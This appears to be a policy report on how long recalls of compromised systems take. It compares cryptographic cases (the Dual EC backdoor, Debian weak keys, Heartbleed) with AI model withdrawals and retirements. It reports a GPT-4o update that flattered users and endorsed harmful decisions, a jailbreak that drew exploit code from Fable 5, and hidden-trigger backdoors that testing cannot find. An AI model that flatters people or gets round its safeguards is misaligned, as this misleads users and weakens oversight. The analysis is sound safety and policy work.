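It had a point, since Shumow and Ferguson had shown only that a back door was possible. Evidence that one existed came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the *New York Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately recommended against using Dual EC.

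| Event | Date | Years since the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Shumow and Ferguson's talk | August 2007 | 0 |
| Juniper adds Dual EC to its ScreenOS software | October 2008 | 1.2 |
| NIST recommends against Dual EC | September 2013 | 6.1 |
| NIST drops it from the draft of its revised standard | April 2014 | 6.7 |
| NIST publishes the final revision without it | June 2015 | 7.8 |
| Juniper, still shipping it, announces a break-in | December 2015 | 8.3 |

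Six of those years passed before anyone with authority acted. A warning about a foundation model could stall in the same way if researchers could show that its developer could have hidden a trigger, but they couldn't produce the trigger itself. Counting from NIST's advice in September 2013, Juniper had been exposed for 27 months by the time of the announcement.

### Why users did not know they had it

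Most cryptographers thought Dual EC was dead by the end of 2007, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST's own validation list showed it in dozens of commercial libraries. It was also the default random number generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library, reportedly under a deal in which the NSA paid the company $10 million. Many encryption products used BSAFE, according to the security news site Threatpost. A buyer of one of these products would see its name and perhaps a security certificate, but not which library or generator it used.

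A module on the validation list could be harmless, because most of the listed modules contained more than one generator and might use another by default (NIST, 2014). NIST advised federal agencies and other buyers to ask their vendors.

Juniper Networks made firewalls that ran ScreenOS and also provided virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices. In October 2013 the company wrongly told customers that ScreenOS used Dual EC safely. It said that it had generated its own *Q* and that ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator before using it.

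Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that the second generator never ran. Its loop was meant to repeat until a counter passed 31, but an earlier routine used the same counter and left it at 32. ScreenOS therefore sent Dual EC's raw output onto the network. An accredited laboratory certified the product without noticing the bug, and several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine also missed it.

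In 2012 an unknown intruder replaced the *Q* in Juniper's source code with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper shipped the altered code in official releases for more than three years before finding the change in a code review. No test of the output could have revealed it, because the numbers still looked random to anyone who didn't know *d*. Testing the outputs of a model with a backdoor presents the same difficulty.

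Juniper first responded by rolling back to its original *Q*. But the company has never said how it generated that point, so customers had no way to know whether someone held the matching *d*. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results. A provider that rolled a tampered model back to an earlier version would likewise have to show that the earlier version was clean.

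### Debian's weak keys

In September 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux that many servers run, edited its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL to silence a warning from a testing tool. The edit also removed nearly all the randomness OpenSSL used to make keys, leaving mainly the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,768 that the computer gives each running program. Allowing for a few differences between machines, there were 294,912 possible keys of each size, and an attacker could generate all of them in hours or days.

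Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008 and published a fixed version, but updating the software did not repair keys that the flawed version had already made. The Debian Wiki lists the programs whose keys needed attention, including mail servers, VPNs, remote login tools and a password manager. Some weak keys had also been copied to computers that never ran Debian. Websites that replaced a key had to apply to a certificate authority for a new certificate. US-CERT (2008), the US government's computer emergency team, warned that updated servers might refuse users who still had weak keys.

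Anyone could list the weak keys, so researchers could track their replacement from outside. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, connected every day to more than 50,000 web servers that people at a Californian university had visited. They started four days after the announcement and found 751 servers with weak keys. Almost six months later, about 30% of those servers still had them. The figure was 49% when servers that shared a certificate were counted as one.

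Earlier studies of software flaws had found a burst of repairs that ended within about a month. Owners replaced the weak Debian keys much more evenly. The pace rose for roughly the first six weeks, and replacement was still going on after five months. Some owners replaced a weak key simply because their certificate was due for renewal, which partly explains the pattern. Yilek and colleagues add that delay could be rational, because an attacker who knew the old key could often go on impersonating the site after the key was replaced, as many browsers did not check whether the old certificate was still valid.

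Certificate authorities could have refused every weak key but didn't do so reliably. Yilek and colleagues saw 34 cases in which a new certificate was issued for a key that was still weak, and in 16 of these the same authority had recertified the same key. Fourteen years after the announcement, a draft rule from the CA/Browser Forum (2022), which brings together authorities and browser makers, included an explicit requirement that authorities check for Debian weak keys.

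Some of the weak Debian keys remained in use long after the study ended. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 count of 31,111 servers that still used one for remote login, 0.34% of those with the relevant type of key. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) examined the keys with which organisations sign their email. Of 355,055 records, 855 used a weak Debian key, including those of Cisco, Oracle and the password manager 1Password. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 31.6 million login keys collected from code-sharing sites such as GitHub, 139 were made with weak randomness, the type of fault that includes Debian's.

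These counts cover different uses, so they can't be read as a single trend, and all the shares are tiny. But not all of the remaining weak keys belonged to obscure organizations. The Czech email provider Seznam told Böck that its weak key was harmless because the company no longer signed mail with it. The key was still published, though, so an attacker could have used it to forge Seznam's mail. The company later fixed the problem.

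Of the 855 email key records, 777 contained the same key, and most of these pointed to a record kept by one supplier, Cakemail. Cakemail apparently later replaced its key, and all the customers whose records pointed there would have received the new one without doing anything. Similarly, a provider can change the model behind an API without its customers having to act.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was another bug in OpenSSL, this time in the original library. A feature called Heartbeat lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The message includes a declared length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a one-byte message, declare it to be 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the server's private key. The bug entered OpenSSL's released versions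 in March 2012, and the project announced it and released a fix on 7 April 2014.

The administrator of a vulnerable website then had three jobs:

1. **Patch the software.** This stopped further leaks but did nothing about a key that someone had already copied.
2. **Replace the key.** The site needed a new private key and a new certificate to go with it.
3. **Revoke the old certificate.** Until it expired, a thief with the old key could use it to impersonate the site. The certificate authority had to add it to a list of certificates that browsers should reject.

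Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. After 22 hours, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe. On 9 April, two days after the bug was announced, 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching slowed sharply after about two weeks, and on 4 June 3.1% were still vulnerable. These shares are slightly too low, because the scanner sometimes recorded a vulnerable server as safe when the connection timed out.

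Vulnerable servers were also being patched across the rest of the internet. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned it daily from 10 to 13 April, which included a weekend, and found that the number of vulnerable web servers fell by 17%, from 1.76 million to 1.47 million. Durumeric and colleagues found that ten networks, mostly hosting companies and cloud providers, held more than half of the vulnerable servers. In one 24-hour period two weeks after the announcement, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few of those companies patched their machines.

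Far fewer administrators did the other two jobs. Durumeric and colleagues followed the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April for a month. Their percentages imply that out of every 1,000:

- 730 patched the software;
- 101 replaced the certificate, though 14 of these kept the old private key and so gained nothing;
- 19 replaced the certificate and also revoked the old one.

These sites had already missed the first two days, so they were probably slower than average. But a wider count of every popular site that was ever vulnerable shows the same gap. By the end of April, about 90% of the affected certificates were on patched servers, but site owners had replaced only 27% and revoked less than 13%. Sixteen weeks after the announcement, they had replaced only 30% and revoked 14%.

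Replacing a key took more work than installing an update, and the need for it was less obvious, because nobody could tell whether an attacker had copied a particular key. Some authorities charged for revocation. The volume of revocations also strained the system for publishing them. Authorities handled about as many revocations in three months as in the previous three years, and one list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes because a single large customer, Cloudflare, revoked its certificates. Cloudflare estimated that distributing that list cost about $400,000 a month.

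A model recall would have the same kind of unfinished business. If the letter-drafting firm changed its model overnight, the wrong doses would still be in the letters the old model had written, and somebody at each hospital would have to find and correct them. A count of products that had switched models would not include this work, just as a count of patched servers says nothing about stolen keys. (Models that other developers derived from the faulty one raise a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

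### Whether urgency shortened the remainder

The usual course of repairs is a fast first wave and then a long remainder. A simple formula describes it. If *r* is the share of owners who never act and *h* is the number of days in which half of the others do, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

*U*(*t*) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Urgency could make *h* smaller, *r* smaller, or both. Yilek and colleagues report that earlier serious flaws had an *h* of roughly 10 to 20 days. Durumeric and colleagues' figures imply that between half and four-fifths of the popular sites vulnerable to Heartbleed had patched within two days, so *h* was two days or less. Publicity and the obvious danger made the first wave of patching much faster.

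The effect on *r* is harder to see. By early June, only 6% to 13% of the popular sites that had been vulnerable at the start still were, but patching had almost stopped. Attacks, which had begun within 22 hours of the announcement according to Durumeric and colleagues' observations, continued. Certificate replacement after Heartbleed also levelled off, with 70% of the certificates that needed replacing still not replaced.

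The Debian case is a useful comparison with Heartbleed because its keys were certainly compromised. Durumeric and colleagues found that administrators patched Heartbleed faster than they had replaced Debian keys, but replaced certificates exposed to Heartbleed more slowly. Debian key replacement didn't start quickly, yet after six months it had reached about 70% of servers. Certainty that the old keys were bad, helped by ordinary expiry, seems to have got a larger share of keys replaced in the end than alarm over Heartbleed did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two events were six years apart and involved different groups of websites.

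Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether notifying network operators led them to patch. Three weeks after the announcement, they looked up contact addresses for networks that still had vulnerable machines and randomly split the contacts into two halves. They wrote to the first half on 28 April and to the second on 7 May. Eight days after the first messages, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second half, who had not yet been notified. The second half caught up after receiving their messages, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of each half had started patching.

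A direct message with a list of the affected machines therefore worked where weeks of news coverage had not. All 17 recipients who answered a short survey had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. They most often said that they did not control the remaining machines or that their own scans had missed them. The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, which the later discussion of inventories covers.

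The experiment left out 56% of the machines that were still vulnerable in late April. These were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. Durumeric and colleagues did not write to the owners because most probably had no way to install a fix.

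## Hosted models that were switched off or ordered out

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off for every customer without their help, which the maker of a printer with the Heartbleed bug can't do. OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o this way in April 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But when the US government ordered its agencies in February 2026 to stop using Claude, each agency had to remove the model from its own systems. Some took hours, and the Pentagon took about seven months.

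### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

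The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. O'Brien and colleagues' milder measures, such as blocking particular users, depend on the provider knowing who its users are.

The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute to record when it shut down. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, logged the first failure at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic probably spent most of the delay deciding what to do rather than doing the technical work. Willison was already quoting the company's public statement at 9:01pm, so customers who saw it that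 Friday evening had about an hour's warning.

The error message named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, as the replacement. In Willison's test, the API returned an error instead of switching models automatically, so a program built the same way would have failed until somebody changed the model name in its settings. Willison continued working with Opus 4.8 the next day. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

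The government only partly explained its reasons. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. CyberScoop (2026) reported that an Amazon report about a jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity capabilities had alarmed the administration. Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

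Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so researchers will find a narrow jailbreak in almost any new model, and that no provider could launch a new model if one were enough for a recall. The company also tried the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

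The argument is good if the government's threshold was really that low. Outsiders can't easily tell, because most of what they know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison. There is also a case for shutting down a three-day-old model before investigating, since customers lose less than they would after building products on it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process for doing so.

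Anthropic eventually patched the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited a little longer.

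The shutdown is strong evidence that a provider can stop a hosted model within hours, even one with a huge number of users. It is much less informative about replacing a model, because few firms could have built, tested and sold a product around Fable 5 in three days, and the models they had used the week before were still running. Opus 4.8 was a safe fallback only because the reported problem was a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. If someone had poisoned training data that both models shared, customers would have had to stop using Anthropic's models altogether and check the work Fable 5 had already done for them.

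### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 comes closer to a recall for misaligned behaviour. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful decisions.

OpenAI reported on 2 May that it had changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was therefore in use for about four days, including about a day after OpenAI decided to remove it.

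OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users noticed the problem quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A backdoor with a secret trigger would not have shown up this way.

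Conditions for the rollback were nearly ideal. OpenAI had a recent version it trusted, ran the model on its own servers, and had put the update into its own chatbot, so few other companies had to do anything. The case supports an estimate of about a day for returning a hosted model to a known good version, but gives no basis for estimating how long it would take to deal with a fault present in every earlier version.

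A few months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and had come to treat it as a companion. Within a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and within about a week they had it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

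This was a product decision, not a response to a fault, and developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI might well have refused to restore the model if it had been dangerous. But some of those users were probably attached to the same warmth that the April update had exaggerated. People may resist the recall of a misaligned model if they like the behaviour that makes it faulty.

### The order to remove Claude

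The US government's removal of Claude began with a policy dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use the model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that he also allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and the formal notice followed in the first week of March.

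The civilian agencies moved at very different speeds. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* gives the responses of several:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, stopped using Claude shortly after the president's announcement. It was still trying the model out and expected no effect on its work.
- The Department of Health and Human Services also cut off access at once. By Monday it was calling this temporary, and it told its divisions to work out which systems depended on Claude but not to change any of them until formal guidance arrived.
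- The Treasury moved roughly 100 software engineers to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. A spokesman said that the migration had "proceeded easily".
- NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both listed as using Claude's Sonnet 3.5. It said that it would meet the six-month deadline.

The State Department replaced Claude in its internal chatbot, StateChat, which thousands of staff use for drafting, translation and summaries. A person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order showed the department was right to build StateChat on several models. The department accepted a weaker model in return for a quick change. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, citing Reuters, identifies the replacement as GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was then almost a year old.

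Most of these agencies used Claude to assist people who could do the work without it or with another tool. Programmers in particular can change assistants without rebuilding the software they have already written. These quick exits are therefore weak evidence that a product like the hospital letter-drafting program could switch as quickly, because it contains the model and needs testing before it can run on another one.

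### The Pentagon's seven months

The Pentagon set a deadline and then moved it twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) draws on internal memos for several of these dates:

- 27 February: Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August.
- 6 March: Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered removal within 180 days, by 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work where no viable alternative existed. Systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence were to come first, according to Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, and contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors.
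- 17 March: Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need over a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported.
- 2 April: Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.
- 21 May: The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, seven weeks after the second memo.
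- 8 June: The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- 9 July: The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.
- 10 September: Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.
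- 5 October: The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries the story in Spanish.

The last report came 220 days after the original order. Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The figure also does not cover contractors' own systems, where suppliers may have built Claude into software without the contractor's knowledge. The Pentagon relied on contractors to find such uses and report them through an online form.

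The Office of Personnel Management accepted an outage to keep its exposure close to zero, whereas the Pentagon stayed exposed to avoid one, using Claude in the war with Iran while it looked for replacements. That was reasonable if Claude was working properly, as its users thought it was. Davies warned in her March memo that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, but the April version no longer called the company an unacceptable supply chain risk.

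The courts also gave officials reason to wait. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Four weeks later, in a separate case, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). (The later discussion of legal powers covers the basis for these orders.) In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

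The seven months are therefore an uncertain guide to how long a recall for a hidden defect would take. Proof that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports would have removed most of the reasons for delay, but a real defect would also have made the job harder. Without one, the Pentagon could rely on the old model until each replacement was ready, and it did not have to check months of Claude's work for errors.

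### When Maven stopped using Claude

The accounts conflict over the Maven Smart System, the best-known product that depended on Claude. The military uses Maven, a Palantir platform, for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC reported on 5 October that, according to its sources, Claude had still been in Maven the previous week.

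Both accounts could be partly right, because Maven has many users and they did not all change together. In March, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*) that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, two months before the Air Force issued its order. Palantir may also have made another model the default while some older workflows still called Claude. Or one of the accounts may be wrong, since Michael was defending his department's progress and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

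The disagreement matters because few downstream products are watched as closely as Maven was. Its supplier was known, the order to remove the model was public, and reporters were following the change. If the date Claude left Maven is still uncertain by several months, an announcement that an ordinary product has changed models is worth checking. A log of which model answered each request would settle the date, but neither side has published one.

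### What slowed the work

Loading a different model was easy, but several other parts of the change took longer. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models".

Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model cleared for use on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon had no approved substitute. Michael said he realised this in January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its raid on Venezuela. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes his fear that the software might stop or refuse in the middle of the next operation. In September he called the reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it expected minimal effects because no part of its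 work depended on a single vendor, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Any substitute also needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In March the head of a security contractor estimated, in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. By its own account, the Pentagon finished sooner. It had strong political reasons to hurry the approvals, and within hours of the ban OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply classified networks. A hospital or bank looking for a new model might have neither that political pressure nor a supplier lined up so quickly.

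Suppliers had built other software around the model. Reuters' sources said Maven contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, likewise attributes the missed August target to Claude's presence in several systems. The model could also be entirely hidden behind a chain of suppliers. FedScoop found that the Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to review security incidents through a product from Andesite AI, which got the model from Amazon's cloud service.

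Many Claude users didn't want to give it up. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency said the agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Developers stood to lose the agents (programs that use the model to carry out tasks) they had built to search large amounts of data. Staff in some offices went back to sorting data by hand in Excel. These accounts date from March, when staff had lost Claude or expected to, and few had a good replacement.

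Kahn also worried about the period just after a change. People who have worked with a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. Its replacement makes different mistakes, which they may miss because they are still checking for the old ones. So a replacement that works on the first day and scores just as well on tests may still be less safe for a while than the model it replaced. For a product like the letter-drafting program, this would mean extra checks on drafts for some time after the switch.

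By the autumn, the people in charge described the change as painless. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, and Sankar said in the same interview that this was driving its commercial growth, so he had a reason to describe the switch as easy. His statement is consistent with the old model staying on until the new ones were ready, but it is hard to reconcile with the staff who had gone back to Excel, unless he meant only military operations.

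## How applications react when a provider retires a model

The Pentagon could leave Claude running until a replacement was ready, but most customers of a hosted model can't, because the provider decides when it stops. AI companies retire older models several times a year, and each retirement forces every application that still uses the model to change. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code to find out when developers made these changes, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown.

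Retirements are good evidence about *R*, the time a product needs to get a replacement working. The conditions are easier than in a recall, because customers usually have weeks or months of warning and a recommended successor. Retirements provide little evidence about exposure, since the old model is normally sound and requests to it stop on a fixed day.

### How much notice customers get

A scheduled retirement starts with a deprecation and ends with a shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. On 23 November 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. The main suppliers have quite different rules:

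| Supplier | Usual notice | Requests after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest possible date at release and a firm date later; 2 weeks for previews | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Go to a newer model, or fail if the customer has reserved capacity |
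| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | Fail |

Notice periods can shrink. In autumn 2024 Anthropic still promised six months' notice for most models. OpenAI gave three months' notice instead of six when it announced in October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would stop in January. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was "without required notice". In February 2026 Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

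Nor would the periods hold in an emergency. Besides OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance, Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement at shorter notice if a model has a security problem. (The later discussion of contract terms covers the notice that a customer can insist on.)

As on Bedrock, a reseller's dates can differ from the developer's. OpenAI will serve GPT-4.1 until 14 January 2027, but Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the model's retirement date on its own cloud. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Companies that build on a model can then pass the notice on to their own customers. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, which runs a service for automating office work, told its customers that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus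 4 would fail after that date unless they replaced the model.

IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* says that each answer from a deprecated model comes with a deprecation warning, so the running program receives the notice as well as the people notified by email. IBM gives as little as 30 days' notice for other companies' models.

If a provider redirects requests from a retired model to a newer one, applications avoid an error message but can still go wrong. Google announced on 2 November 2026 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that the newer model does not accept some of the older model's settings, so some programs would break anyway. Others would keep running on a model their developers had never tested. If this happened to the letter-drafting firm, the hospitals would have no outage, but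 nobody would know whether the doses were right.

### How Kim counted the migrations

GitHub, a site where developers share code, records each saved change to a project as a commit, with a short message by its author. Kim searched for messages from 2024 to September 2026 that named a retired model or service and used a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and measured timing using the 3,933 that concerned completed shutdowns.

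Many of the matches were false. Two graduate researchers independently labelled the same 300 commits, and both judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Most of the others updated a list of models, moved a project onto the retired model instead of off it, or just mentioned its name.

False matches were more common before a shutdown than after one, so the raw count made developers look more punctual than they were. Let *E* and *L* be the numbers of commits before and after the shutdown, and *g*ₑ and *g*ₗ the shares of each that are genuine. The corrected late share is

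*g*ₗ*L* / (*g*ₑ*E* + *g*ₗ*L*).

In the raw data, 72% of commits were late. If a late commit is about 1.8 times as likely to be genuine as an early one, 82% of genuine commits were late. Kim made this correction separately for each provider and gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

### Most changes came weeks after the shutdown

The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late changes, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. The later estimate of recall times is based on a curve fitted to these figures.

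Many developers seem to have first noticed a retirement when the model was shut down. Anthropic gave about 60 days' warning of three retirements, but developers made 25 times as many changes in the first week after the shutdowns as in an average week of the two months before. In several commit messages, developers said they had learned of the retirement from an error. Kim points out that a provider's email goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor.

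Popular projects were no more likely than obscure ones to make changes on time. Experience did not help much either. In the 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late at the first retirement and 73% at later ones, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22. With so few projects, Kim could rule out a large improvement but not a smaller one.

### Whether longer notice helps

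Developers were late less often when they had more notice. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. The figures for single retirements vary more:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations counted | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
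| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late migration (the chance that it is late divided by the chance that it isn't) change with the length of notice. Multiplying the notice by about 2.7 cuts the estimated odds by 74% to 78%, and doubling it cuts them by a little over 60%. If 90% of developers were late with 60 days' notice, the regression would predict that about 78% would be late with 120 days.

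The regression doesn't prove that the extra notice caused the improvement. Anthropic's notice periods were nearly all short and OpenAI's were mostly long, so any other difference between the two companies' customers would look like an effect of notice. Even among four OpenAI retirements with 179 to 183 days' notice, late shares ranged from 59% to 97%.

The study also covers thousands of commits but far fewer independent cases, because everyone who used a given model got the same amount of notice. If each of the 13 retirements is counted as one case, longer notice still correlates with fewer late changes, but a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

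Much of the apparent benefit of a year's notice comes from the Assistants API, which was unusual because developers had to rewrite code to leave it, not just change a model's name. The bigger job may have made them plan ahead. Its late share is also too low, because OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026 and Kim stopped collecting data in September, which left about five weeks at most for late changes to appear. If only 27% of them had appeared by then, as in the data overall, the eventual late share would be over a third. That is still much lower than for any of the 60-day retirements.

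Developers seem to respond little to a shutdown date that can change. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and Kim found that developers stopped using it at a nearly constant rate from February to July, with no rush before or after either date. Kim couldn't tell whether there was no rush because Google had switched the model off gradually or because few of these projects depended on it.

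Longer notice probably helps, but how much is uncertain. A recall would come with little or no notice, so the closest comparison in these data is Anthropic's retirements with 60 days' notice.

### How much work a change takes

Most of the changes were tiny. Kim sorted the applications into four types based on signs in their code. The simplest only send prompts to a model, while retrieval applications also look up documents for the model to use. The other two types are agents and applications built on a fine-tuned model.

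| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because developers have to repeat the extra training on a new model. The sample contained only 62 fine-tuned applications.

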